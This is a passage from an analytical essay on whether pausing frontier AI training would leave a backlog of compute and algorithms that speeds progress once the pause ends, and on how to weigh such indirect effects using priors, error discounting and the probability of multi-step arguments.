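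The factor for algorithms has the same mistake because it is pegged to the chips. It might still be about right for other reasons. A narrow cap wouldn't stop the hobbyists the opponent mentions, who get models to run faster on their own machines, or stop researchers from using existing models to help look for better methods. But making a model cheaper to run doesn't always make the next one cheaper to train. Stein-Perlman notes that some improvements appear, or start to help, only at larger scales, and nobody could try those scales under a cap.

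Doubling spending every year is modest by the standards of the AI boom. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's stock of compute was growing by about 2.2 times a year. It also found that capital spending across the biggest cloud companies took about three years after GPT-4's release to quadruple. But those companies could see the returns as they spent. Investors usually scale up in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and check what each step earns before paying for the next, which they couldn't do during a pause.

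The total supply of AI compute also limits how much chips and money together can enlarge a training run. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, AI compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to late 2026. At that rate, which comes from the height of a boom, capacity would grow about 18-fold in three years. The opponent's figures for chips and money together imply that the largest run would grow 512-fold. Its share of all AI compute would have to become about 28 times as large as it is today, so a run that now uses 4% would need more than the total supply.

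Even so, the size of the jump isn't what matters most. Without a pause, effective compute would also have grown enormously. The opponent puts the historical growth in spending on the largest runs at threefold a year, so on the same assumptions three ordinary years would bring a factor of 64 × 64 × 27, or about 110,000. What matters is how fast potential grows during the pause compared with its usual speed. If each doubling of effective compute adds about the same amount of capability, the comparison looks like this:

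| Assumptions for a three-year pause | Backlog when it ends | Growth without a pause | Speed of potential during the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent's figures | 32,768 | 110,592 | 90% of usual |
| Chips improve 8-fold, not 64-fold | 4,096 | 13,824 | 87% |
| The same, and spending doesn't grow | 512 | 13,824 | 65% |
| The same, and algorithms improve at half speed | 64 | 13,824 | 44% |

In the earlier worked example, a three-year pause shortens the informative stretch if potential grows at more than half its usual speed, and does more harm than good above three quarters. Those thresholds come from invented numbers and shouldn't carry much weight. Correcting the chip factor, the most obvious error in the calculation, hardly changes the last column, because slower chips would have slowed AI without a pause as well. Freezing the growth in spending changes it a great deal. The opponent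 can therefore be wrong by a factor of 8 about chips and still be right to worry, as long as spending keeps growing.

### Does the money depend on the frontier?

Critics of the overhang argument think investment in AI would not keep growing during a pause. Companies improve chips, build factories and data centres, and hire researchers because AI developers are buying. If a pause cut those purchases, companies would invest less in all of these, fewer people would enter the field, and a smaller backlog of unused advances would build up.

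Nvidia got about 93% of its revenue from data centres in the quarter that ended in October 2026 ($107.6 billion of $115.8 billion). This greatly weakens the older reply that Nvidia is a video game company with plenty of customers who don't train frontier models.

Suppliers further back in the supply chain depend on AI to different degrees. An AI chip packages advanced logic, which does the calculating, together with high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips took over 90% of the world's supply of that packaging and memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. If AI demand had vanished that year, the makers of phones and computers would have kept paying for better logic, but the packaging and memory lines would have lost nearly all their customers. AI's share of advanced logic is rising quickly. Chiam and colleagues expected AI to take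 just under 60% of the 3-nanometre output of TSMC, the dominant manufacturer of advanced chips, in 2026, and 86% in 2027. A broad pause would therefore slow chip-making more now than it would have in 2023.

But the frontier labs account for only part of the demand for AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. At the three companies Epoch AI examined, final training runs were a small share of spending on research compute. A cap on only the largest runs would therefore directly remove very little demand.

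Demand for chips also exceeds supply. Chiam and colleagues describe a market in which rents for chips almost two generations old are still rising and TSMC can't meet demand for two years because it lacks factory space. Critics took an earlier shortage as evidence against a burst, since manufacturers who are cautious in a boom would be more cautious in a pause. They have a point about the caution, since the AI boom began in late 2022 and TSMC's capital spending didn't pass its previous peak until 2025. But a manufacturer with more orders than it can fill can lose some customers and still sell everything it makes. Under a narrow cap, other buyers would take the chips that frontier labs no longer wanted.

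A broad halt to new models would give companies less reason to build factories, which they finance years before production begins, partly because they expect better models to need them. The critics therefore have a good case against the claim that a broad, long pause would leave a huge backlog, but a much weaker one against the same claim about a cap on the largest runs, which is the kind of pause people have proposed most often.

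### How fast could anyone use the backlog?

The potential that builds up during a pause does little harm if labs take years to use it. Critics of the overhang argument point out that many of the steps have to happen in order, and that people who value the time just before dangerous AI usually expect that period to be short anyway, perhaps a couple of years. If labs take that long to use up the backlog, safety researchers lose nothing. The catch-up argument works only if labs get through the backlog in months.

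Epoch AI has estimated how long it takes to get more compute, depending on how much a lab wants:

| What the lab has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
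| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new, advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to lead times. If OpenAI's stock of compute kept growing at its 2025 pace, the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to push that to about 2035. These are typical figures, and a determined company can beat them, as Elon Musk's xAI did when it built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

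Lead times therefore limit how much new capacity a lab could add when a pause ends, but they hardly limit what it could do with chips already in place. If data centres kept filling up during the pause to serve existing models, a lab could switch much of that hardware to training within weeks or months. Epoch AI itself thought labs could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two, even with slower investment, by giving training a larger share of the compute they have.

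Some of this hardware overhang exists without any pause, so racing ahead wouldn't avoid it. A reader of *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train and needs about eight to run. *If Anyone Builds It* makes the related point that once a lab has finished training a powerful model, the same hardware can run many copies of it.

Long lead times also mean that a short pause would barely affect supply. Technology Magazine's *TSMC and the Battle to Cope with Surging AI Chip Demand* puts the company's planned capital spending for 2026 at $52 billion to $56 billion, up from $40.9 billion in 2025. Much of the equipment this buys takes 12 to 18 months to deliver, and TSMC is unlikely to cancel it because of a six-month pause. Potential would then keep growing at nearly full speed, but it wouldn't grow much in six months. During a five-year pause, suppliers would have time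 to cut back. Catch-up would probably be greatest after a pause of two or three years, which is long enough for potential to build up from orders already placed but too short for the lost demand to show up in supply.

### The opposite forecast

After a pause, wolajacy predicts an AI winter, with no burst of progress to worry about. The forecast assumes that only two forces drive AI progress: Moore's law, the long-run improvement in chips, and growth in investment, which also depends on the cost of debt and market sentiment. If a pause scared investors off, only Moore's law would be left.

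Heninger describes much the same mechanism and finds it reassuring. He says new technologies depend on hype, and a ban is a sign to investors and students that this one won't be the next big thing. Investors can return quickly when a ban ends, but people who have moved to other careers take longer.

wolajacy mentions the "Jensen Huang crisis" as evidence that markets take fright easily. Huang, Nvidia's founder, had stepped down as chief executive. The company's first results after his departure showed no sign of a slump. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that revenue was 20% higher than in the previous quarter, and that Nvidia expected about $130 billion in the next one. Customers had probably ordered most of those chips well in advance, so the results are weak evidence of how investors would react to a pause. They do suggest that a fright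 in the stock market needn't quickly lead to a fall in chip production.

A winter also wouldn't be the end of AI. Chips would keep improving slowly, and if development resumed, as Grace expects, the same money would buy more than before. A winter is terrible to wolajacy, who thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Someone who mainly fears dangerous AI might be quite happy with a winter, since it would be a longer slowdown than they had asked for.

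Whether progress would catch up depends largely on when investors expect the pause to end. They will withdraw money if they think it may never end, but they may buy more chips in advance if they are sure it will end on a certain date. A fixed end date therefore makes an AI winter less likely and a burst of progress more likely. Something like this advance buying seems to have happened with memory chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* can't attribute about 38% of the high-bandwidth memory supply in late 2024 to any of the chip designers it tracks. That share is unusually large, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling before US export controls took effect.

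### What would settle it

Part of the question can be tested. Two teams could start with the same small model and the same final budget. One would train a series of intermediate models on the way up, and the other would go straight to the largest. If their final models were about equally good, that would be strong evidence that labs can skip steps after a pause. Researchers could do this cheaply at small scale, though the result might not hold for frontier models. They could also test how many of the improvements found on small models still work on much larger ones, which would show how much algorithmic progress can build up under a cap.

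Answering the question about money would require commercial information about how much of the planned spending on chips, data centres and power is already committed, how much revenue from existing models could cover, and how much makes sense only if better models arrive. If existing models could justify most of it, potential would keep growing at close to its usual speed under a cap. If most of it depends on the next few generations of models, the last two rows of the 32,000-fold table are nearer the truth. Chip suppliers, cloud companies and their lenders must have some idea of the answer. A government considering a pause could require them to disclose what they know, then check whether they changed their orders after it announced one.

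On the evidence so far, some catch-up looks likely after a cap that applied only to the largest training runs and ended on a fixed date. Full catch-up within a few months would require that chips were cheap, spending had not fallen, and developers could skip steps. Only the condition on spending has much evidence behind it, and only for a narrow cap. A broad pause without a fixed end date would probably leave a much smaller backlog, but nobody has shown that a government could bring about such a pause.

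## Why ask more proof of an indirect effect than of a direct one?

Catch-up after a pause is plausible, but nobody knows how large it would be. Critics of the overhang argument think this is far too little to count against a slowdown. One of them accepts that an indirect effect sometimes outweighs the direct one, but says people should expect that it won't until they have examined the particular case, which takes more than pointing out that an overhang is possible.

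Grace makes a similar point about how much thought has gone into a plan. She says some actions are robustly good, while others are good only if one detailed model is right, and terrible if it is wrong. The less people have thought about a question, the closer they should stay to the robustly good actions. Someone who has only just thought of borrowing a lot of money for a fancy car probably shouldn't do it, because that is usually a poor choice. After a month of thought, they might have good reason to believe their case is a rare exception.

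She counts slowing dangerous technology among the robustly good things. But her example of a plan that is terrible if wrong is pushing forward an arms race between superpowers, which goes well beyond declining to slow down. She is less critical of the catch-up argument itself, which she thinks could go either way. Her complaint in 2022 was that people adopted an elaborate model at once and then stopped thinking. People have since argued about overhangs for years, so by her rule the argument deserves more consideration now, though how much more depends on what they did with the time. A month helps the car buyer because they can look up interest rates and check what they earn, but the arguments about overhangs have produced few such figures.

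None of this explains why indirect effects in particular should need extra proof. The usual explanation is that people estimate them badly. An indirect effect depends on the direct effect and also on how people respond to it, so an estimate of it contains the error in the first and adds the error in the second. (Multiplying many uncertain steps causes further trouble.)

### How error shrinks an estimate

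In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator, worked out how a large error should affect an estimate. He was arguing with donors who ranked charities by their best guess of the good done per dollar. They admitted that the guesses were rough, but thought this didn't matter as long as a guess was as likely to be too low as too high.

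Karnofsky asks readers to choose between a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an old one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the old one. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, adjusts for the number of reviews by giving every beer ten imaginary ones at the site's average, which was then 3.66. The same formula would give the new restaurant 3.97 stars and the old one 4.70.

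Few policies come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky replaces the imaginary reviews with a *prior*, meaning what one would have expected before seeing the estimate. The prior is a bell curve that shows how good or bad actions of this kind tend to be, and the estimate has a bell curve of its own for its likely error. Dario Amodei, not yet at Anthropic, did the mathematics for him. The best guess is an average of the prior's centre and the raw estimate, in which each counts in inverse proportion to its variance (the square of its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread). If the prior is centred on zero, this becomes

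adjusted estimate = raw estimate × prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

Suppose we estimate that a slowdown has a direct benefit of 1, with a standard error of 0.5, and an indirect harm of 2, with a standard error of 2, in arbitrary units. Suppose also that the prior for each effect has a standard deviation of 1.

| | Raw estimate | Error | Share that survives | Adjusted estimate |
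|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct benefit | +1 | 0.5 | 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 | +0.8 |
| Indirect harm | −2 | 2 | 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Total | −1 | | | +0.4 |

Anyone who adds up the raw estimates should oppose the slowdown, and anyone who adds up the adjusted ones should support it.

The total becomes negative again if a closer study of the harm still gives −2 but with an error below about 1.2. If the error were 1, the harm would count as −1 and the total would be −0.2. Three separate estimates of −2 would also be enough if their mistakes were independent, because the error of their average would be about 1.15. Three forecasts that all extrapolate the same trend in chips would hardly be better than one. This is why GiveWell gives extra weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support.

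The total also goes back to being negative if the direct benefit turns out to be harder to estimate than people thought, with an error above about 1.2, while the harm stays as uncertain as before. The formula is the same for direct and indirect effects, so a well-measured indirect effect should count for more than a direct effect that is merely assumed. The benefit of a slowdown that governments might fail to enforce could easily have a large error.

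Discounting an estimate differs from ignoring it, though sometimes only slightly. The next table uses the same prior and shows the average squared distance from the truth (lower is better) for three ways of treating an estimate.

| Error in the estimate | Believe it | Ignore it | Discount it by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |

With an error of 2, ignoring the estimate is nearly as good as discounting it, and far better than believing it. So people who ignore speculative side effects may do quite well. But with an error of 1, ignoring the estimate is as bad as believing it, and with an error of 0.5, ignoring it is by far the worst of the three. Critics who treat an unproven harm as no harm are using a shortcut that works when the evidence is poor but gets worse as the evidence improves.

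Some people try to be careful by cutting an estimate they distrust by a round percentage. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Karnofsky imagines a donor comparing childhood vaccination with research that might help humanity colonise space. The donor cuts the estimate for the space charity by 95%, then by 75%, 80% and 95% again. Together these cuts divide it by 8,000, but the space charity still wins because the initial guess about the value of colonising space was so large. Karnofsky would limit how much any very uncertain argument can affect a decision, however large the effect it points to.

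His formula gives this result when the error grows with the claim. If the error is as large as the estimate, an estimated harm of *X* shrinks to *X*/(*X*² + 1). A harm of 1 counts as 0.5, a harm of 2 as 0.4, and a harm of 10 as about 0.1. Claiming a bigger harm therefore can't make such a rough estimate outweigh the direct benefit of 0.8.

This seems too convenient, and it depends heavily on the bell curve. The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting under the 2011 essay, agreed that people should adjust their estimates but denied that a prior of this shape suits the most extreme cases. A bell curve makes very large effects almost impossible. If they are more common than that, claims of very large effects should be discounted less. This matters for AI because many people on both sides of the catch-up argument think extinction is a real possibility, and people can't learn much about effects of that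 size from experience with ordinary policies.

### Which way does the effect go?

Even a large experiment may not show the direction of an indirect effect, though a rough estimate is often enough for a direct one. *Protection by vaccination of children against typhoid fever* (Qadri, Khanam and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in 150 small districts of Dhaka. Children in half the districts got a typhoid vaccine, and children in the other half got a vaccine against a different disease. The typhoid vaccine cut typhoid among the children who received it by 85%, with a plausible range of 76% to 91%. It might also have protected their neighbours, by leaving fewer people to spread the disease. The estimate for this indirect protection was 19%, but the plausible range ran from 41% less typhoid to 12% more. The direction was unclear partly because the effect was small, and a small effect is hard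 to distinguish from none.

An estimate of an indirect effect can change sign when someone corrects errors in the analysis. A well-known study of deworming in Kenyan schools found that treating pupils also raised attendance at other schools nearby. According to GiveWell, when Aiken and colleagues corrected the study's coding errors, this effect went from +2.0% to −1.7%, and its standard error rose from 1.3% to 3.0%. The original researchers replied that the estimates for more distant schools had become too noisy to be useful, and that leaving them out gave a more accurate total. They also argued that the direct effect was a safe minimum for the total as long as the indirect effects weren't harmful. People disagree about whether that condition holds for slowing AI.

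Catch-up itself isn't a very good target for this complaint. A backlog of chips and ideas can hardly make later progress slower, so the direction of this one effect is fairly clear. But a pause would have other indirect effects, such as frightening investors or leaving behind rules that outlast it, and some of these would slow AI further. What nobody knows is the direction of the total. (If nobody can even estimate it, discounting doesn't help much.)

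When several effects point in different directions, people can choose which one to talk about. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, writes in *Galaxy brain resistance* (2025) that a style of argument has "galaxy brain resistance" if it is hard to use it to justify whatever you have already decided. Arguments from indirect effects have little of this resistance. Suppose a slowdown has four possible indirect effects, all of them actually zero, and somebody estimates each with an error of 2. On average, the most alarming of the four estimates will be about −2, the same as the harm in the worked example. An opponent of the slowdown could honestly report that estimate and leave out the others. A listener should ask what other indirect effects the speaker considered, and be suspicious if there were none.

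### Finding out afterwards

People get better at estimating things when they find out how their estimates turned out, which seldom happens with indirect effects. In *The association between vaccine coverage and herd protection*, Zhang, Ahmmed and colleagues (2026) returned to the Dhaka trial, using data on about 130,000 unvaccinated people in each half. After two years of follow-up, typhoid was 9% less common among those in the districts with the typhoid vaccine, with a range from 57% less common to 91% more common. In households with two or more vaccinated children, the estimate pointed towards harm, but the range was too wide to draw a conclusion.

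The effect may differ from place to place. An earlier trial in Kolkata found that a typhoid vaccine gave unvaccinated residents 44% protection, but more than half of the residents there had received it, compared with about a fifth in Dhaka. So even a well-measured indirect effect in one city may not hold in another, and an effect seen in land speed records is even less likely to hold for AI.

These researchers had random assignment, a comparison group and blood tests. Random assignment also let Qadri and colleagues measure the total effect without separating its parts. Typhoid fell by 57% among all residents, vaccinated or not, with a range of 43% to 68%. When people can measure the total like this, they can stop arguing about whether the indirect part is large. They can't do that for a single worldwide AI pause, because there would be no world without a pause to compare it with.

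The direct effect of a pause is also hard to check. Inspectors could confirm that labs had stopped their largest training runs, but a pause is meant to make dangerous AI arrive later than it otherwise would have, and nobody can observe when that would have been. The difficulty of checking is therefore a good reason to treat direct and indirect effects differently in medicine, but a much weaker one in AI. Because both effects are hard to check, neither people who predict catch-up nor people who predict a useful delay can point to a record of having been right.

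In the 2014 essay, Karnofsky advises reducing the uncertainty in such cases. He says he sometimes sees no problem with an argument and still gives it little weight, and that showing him again that it has no obvious flaw won't change his mind. Better evidence for the steps, or a different argument for the same conclusion, would change it. He also acknowledges that this attitude made him resist, at first, the case for giving to poor countries instead of rich ones and the case for taking certain global catastrophic risks seriously, because both looked to him like naive chains of logic. He later decided that other people had researched them more thoroughly than he had realised. GiveWell therefore uses long chains of reasoning to find and investigate ideas, but mostly relies on several cruder perspectives to make the final choice.

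### When one mistake costs more than the other

Two equally uncertain effects might still deserve different treatment if being wrong about one would be much worse than being wrong about the other. A commenter under the LessWrong post *Bostrom goes unheard* makes the usual argument for AI, that if people are too cautious, they have a thousand years to correct the mistake, but if they aren't cautious enough and alignment fails, everyone dies.

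The asymmetry between permanent and recoverable losses is a reason to be careful with AI, but it doesn't show that direct effects deserve more trust than indirect ones. If the catch-up argument is right, slowing down would be as permanent a mistake as failing to slow down. The asymmetry therefore supports a slowdown only against objections about recoverable losses, such as a few years of lower profits.

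Some of the losses from delay aren't recoverable either. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, starts from much the same premise as the "too clever by half" objection and reaches the opposite conclusion. Barnett thinks people can predict only short-term consequences with any reliability, and is reluctant to impose concrete harms on living people for speculative benefits. But for Barnett the concrete harm is deaths from diseases that AI might have helped to cure, and the speculative benefit is the safety that a slowdown is supposed to bring. Barnett estimates that if AI development stopped for ten years, nearly a billion people would die of disease and ageing who might otherwise have been saved.

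Barnett would consider a one-year delay clearly worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. The second delay is a hundred times longer for each point of risk removed, which leaves a wide range of cases in between. Barnett also thinks that the risk is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it. Somebody who disagrees about either could accept the whole method and still support a pause. The complaint about unpredictable long-term effects works best against people who appeal to the next billion years. Someone who expects AI to kill people alive today is forecasting the coming decades, as Barnett is when predicting the cures.

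Still, Barnett's essay shows that the rule "be suspicious of speculative effects" favours whichever side can call its own effects concrete, and that need not be the side that wants to slow AI.

The principle in the 2014 essay is more useful here. GiveWell holds that the worse the means, the more robust the case for the ends ought to be, and a large claimed benefit can't make up for a weak case. On this view, how much proof the catch-up argument needs depends on what somebody wants to do with it. Deliberately speeding up a technology that one believes may kill everyone, in the hope of a smoother ride later, requires very good evidence. Declining to campaign for a particular six-month pause requires a good deal less. (People disagree about which of the available courses counts as leaving things alone.)

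### Why should the prior be centred on zero?

The sums above all use a prior centred on zero, and an opponent of the slowdown can fairly object that this assumes part of the answer. If restrictions usually provoke a response that undoes some of their benefit, the prior for indirect effects should be centred below zero. Somebody who expected to lose about half of a benefit of 1 might centre it on −0.5. With a weight of 1 on this prior and 1/4 on the estimate of −2, the estimated indirect effect becomes (−0.5 − 0.5)/1.25 = −0.8, which exactly cancels the direct benefit. With any lower centre, the slowdown looks harmful overall.

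There is some evidence for initially assuming an effect of zero. Rossi (1987), in *The Iron Law of Evaluation and Other Metallic Rules*, proposed an "Iron Law" that researchers assessing the net impact of a large social programme should expect to find zero. His "Stainless Steel Law" adds that the better designed the assessment, the more likely it is to find no net impact. The blog post *Null Hypothesis watch* quotes his conclusion that zero is the best guess in advance about any programme's impact. Brown (2023), in *2020 Rossi Award Lecture*, calls the Iron Law somewhat overstated but agrees that failures far outnumber successes. Rossi later wrote in *Iron Law Reconsidered* that the Iron Law was a source of considerable embarrassment because people so easily misunderstand and misuse it.

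Rossi's law would be easy to misuse here. It is about net effects, and a programme can have no net effect either because it did nothing or because it worked as intended until people's responses cancelled the gain. If the second were typical, the prior for indirect effects should be centred roughly as far below zero as the direct effect is above it. The law also applies to intended benefits, so anyone who uses it to dismiss catch-up should be just as doubtful that a slowdown would achieve its purpose.

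A better reply is that a prior centred on zero doesn't rule out large indirect effects. With a standard deviation of 1, about a third of them would be bigger than the direct benefit in the example, half of those helpful and half harmful. Centring the prior on zero only means not assuming that indirect effects tend to be helpful or harmful before there is a reason to. Anyone who does assume this should name the past cases that justify it, because people can make either assumption. Someone who thought mainly of vaccines, whose indirect effects on other people are often helpful, might centre the prior on +0.5. The estimated harm of 2 would then shrink to zero.

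The width of the prior matters as much as its centre. If the standard deviation for both effects is above about 1.9 instead of 1, the errors shrink the estimates less, and the harm in the example is again the larger effect. David Barry, another commenter under the 2011 essay, illustrated the importance of width with an estimate of $100 per life saved, which he assumed was among the best 5% for charities of its kind. The typical charity would then need about $4,500 to save a life if most of these charities differ in cost-effectiveness by up to a factor of 10,000, but only about $260 if they differ by up to a factor of 10.

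GiveWell admits that people can reasonably disagree about which past cases to compare with, and that Karnofsky's own prior comes mostly from intuition, which can be an excuse for believing what one likes. He still objects to people who take rough estimates at face value on the grounds that they have no real prior, since everyone has seen how at least a few actions turned out. He became sceptical about charities because the more closely GiveWell looked at a cost-effectiveness estimate, the more unjustified optimism it tended to find.

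It seems reasonable to start by expecting some harm from catch-up, since a backlog can only speed up later progress. In the example, expecting half a unit of harm is enough to turn a clear case for the slowdown into a tie, so evidence of how past restrictions turned out matters more than refining the formula.

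## How much confidence survives a chain of steps?

Discounting a rough estimate accounts for uncertainty about the size of an indirect effect. But the effect may also never happen, because the argument for it has several steps and any one of them could be false.

In a discussion of compute overhang on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that governments will probably pause AI only after it has put huge numbers of people out of work. By then AI would be close to automating AI research. If the pause left research on algorithms alone, better algorithms would keep reducing the computing power that dangerous AI needs, until the pause collapsed. A user called yams replied that this is worth raising in a general discussion of pauses only if one believes four things:

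- Governments are by far most likely to pause AI because of unemployment.
- An AI that causes that much unemployment is very close to automating AI research.
- After the pause begins, the big advances in algorithms take long enough to arrive that the world's stock of computing power grows in the meantime.
- Those advances still arrive too soon for safety researchers to make meaningful progress.

yams thought the chance of all four being true was low, and that it depended on the terms of the pause.

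Suppose each of the four conditions has a 60% chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all four are true is then 0.6⁴, or about 13%. The conclusion would be false about seven times in eight, though someone who finds every step more likely than not could easily think the conclusion is too. To have an even chance of being right, a four-step argument needs each step to be about 84% likely, and a ten-step argument needs each to be about 93% likely.

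### Why a chain feels stronger than it is

In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel had people choose between bets. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, give these examples:

| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Draw a red marble from a bag that is half red | 0.50 |
| Draw red seven times running from a bag that is 90% red, putting the marble back each time | 0.48 |
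| Draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red | 0.52 |

Most people preferred betting on seven reds in a row to betting on the single draw, and preferred the single draw to at least one red in seven. Both times they chose the less likely bet. Tversky and Kahneman think people start from the number in front of them, 90% or 10%, and don't adjust it enough. People therefore overrate plans in which everything has to go right, and underrate the danger when any one of several things could go wrong. But the chances of winning differed by only two percentage points within each pair of bets, so we can learn the direction of the mistake from these choices but very little about its size.

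Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, measured how much people overestimate the chance of two events happening together. They had 29 students in Basel watch a computer draw marbles from five boxes, then estimate the chance of getting particular marbles from one box or from two at once. The students' estimates were on average 0.03 too high for single boxes and 0.18 too high for pairs. After a second round of watching, they ranked the pairs better, but their estimates for pairs were still 0.17 too high. In another experiment, memory aids for the single probabilities reduced the error.

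Most of the students seemed to average the probabilities when they should have multiplied them. If the chance of getting one marble is 0.5 and the chance of getting the other is 0.8, the chance of getting both is 0.40. An average that gives the lower number 80% of the weight comes to 0.56. An average also can't fall below its smallest input, so someone who averages steps of 0.6 gets 0.6 however many steps there are.

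People misjudge combined events more badly when the events form a story than when they involve marbles. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes a test of 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. They estimated the chances of various events in 1983. One group's typical estimate for a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was 0.14%. The other group's typical estimate for a Russian invasion of Poland together with a complete break in relations was 0.47%, more than three times as high, although the break must be at least as likely as both events together. Similarly, students thought a Californian earthquake that caused a deadly flood (3.1%) was more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America (2.2%).

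Since each forecaster saw only one version, none of them contradicted themselves. Perhaps those who saw the short version hadn't thought of Poland, in which case their estimate of 0.14% was too low. But people also get this wrong when they see both versions together. Tversky and Kahneman described an outspoken former philosophy student called Linda who cared deeply about social justice. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second.

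A causal link between the parts has a similar effect. Students were asked which was more likely, that a randomly chosen man had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55. The second was chosen by 58%. The figure fell to 29% when the second option was that one man had had a heart attack and a different man was over 55. Tversky and Kahneman also found that mentioning a motive in a story about a crime makes the act seem more likely if the motive is reasonable, fairly likely in itself and not obvious. An overhang fits this description rather well. Few people would think of stockpiled chips unprompted, but once they have heard of them, they can easily see how a slowdown could end in a burst of progress.

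Learning of a new mechanism can be a good reason to think an outcome more likely. But it is a mistake to think that a burst caused by stockpiled chips is more likely than a burst from any cause.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

People who know about these experiments can make the opposite mistake. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages Trump would have to get through, gave him an even chance at each, and multiplied. Yudkowsky uses this as an example of what he calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*, where someone divides an outcome into many stages, gives each a middling probability, and ends up with a tiny probability for the whole.

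Trump's success doesn't by itself show that 2% was wrong, because unlikely things happen. Yudkowsky has better evidence from March 2016, when Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put Trump's chances at 74%.

Yudkowsky thinks the main problem was *conditional probability*, the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. A Trump who had won several states would be a much stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind in August, so Silver should have given him higher chances at the later stages. Yudkowsky says that even people who know this find it hard to imagine beforehand how much a surprise would change their minds.

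People also forget that another route may lead to the same outcome. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later account of the idea, points out that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the predicted sixth, a fight at the convention.

People also avoid numbers like 90% for fear of sounding overconfident. The market price in March implied a probability of about 90% for one of the remaining stages and about 80% for the other. Anyone who won't go above 80% for any step can give a ten-step argument at most an 11% chance, whatever it is about. A motivated sceptic will be tempted to add more steps, and can add them to the case that AI is dangerous as easily as to the catch-up argument.

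Treating dependent events as independent can lead to much larger errors than Silver's. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* describes a paediatrician who estimated the chance of two cot deaths in one family, the Clarks. He squared the chance of one death, 1 in 8,500, to get about 1 in 73 million. But there is evidence that cot deaths run in families. If a family that has lost one baby this way had, say, a 1 in 100 chance of losing another, the chance of two deaths would be 1 in 850,000.

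Yudkowsky says he has never used this style of reasoning and advises everybody else to avoid it too. He was harshest about Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people when they die in the hope of reviving them later) will work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps, and had said so in a footnote. For example, he thought it fairly unlikely that reviving somebody as a computer simulation would cost too much, because a world that got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He also said that he had looked for other ways cryonics could succeed and found none with much of a chance, and that he wanted it to work.

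Kaufman admits that it is hard to imagine being surprised, and that his first version had so many categories of "other" that they added up to a 75% chance of failure. But he points out that Yudkowsky gave only two examples of the method failing. Businesses use it all the time to predict how many people will complete a sales process, and he says it works much better than guessing the total. However, businesses can usually count how many people pass each stage, which nobody can do for cryonics or a pause in AI. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, commented under one of Kaufman's Facebook posts that they remembered the top forecasters using the method all the time.

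Multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically correct, so it can't be a fallacy. People go wrong in choosing the numbers, and calling the method a fallacy makes it easy to dismiss an estimate without identifying which number is wrong.

### What happens to the four conditions

The result for a four-step argument depends heavily on how the steps are related:

| How the steps fit together | Calculation | Chance |
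|---|---|---|
| Four independent steps | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 0.13 |
| Four steps, each making the next more likely | 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.39 |
| Two independent routes of 0.39 each | 1 − 0.61 × 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Two routes of 0.39 that share their first step | 0.6 × (1 − 0.35 × 0.35) | 0.53 |

Someone could therefore give the first step only a 60% chance and still think the conclusion more likely than not. But if all the routes depend on that step, adding more routes cannot raise the conclusion's probability above 60%.

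Dependence between steps can also lower the combined probability. For yams's last two conditions to hold, the advances in algorithms must come late enough for computing power to build up, but too early for safety research to make progress. Suppose the advances are equally likely to come at any time in the ten years after a pause begins, computing power needs two years to build up, and safety research needs five years to make progress. The conditions have separate chances of 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But both hold only if the advances come between years two and five, which has a 30% chance.

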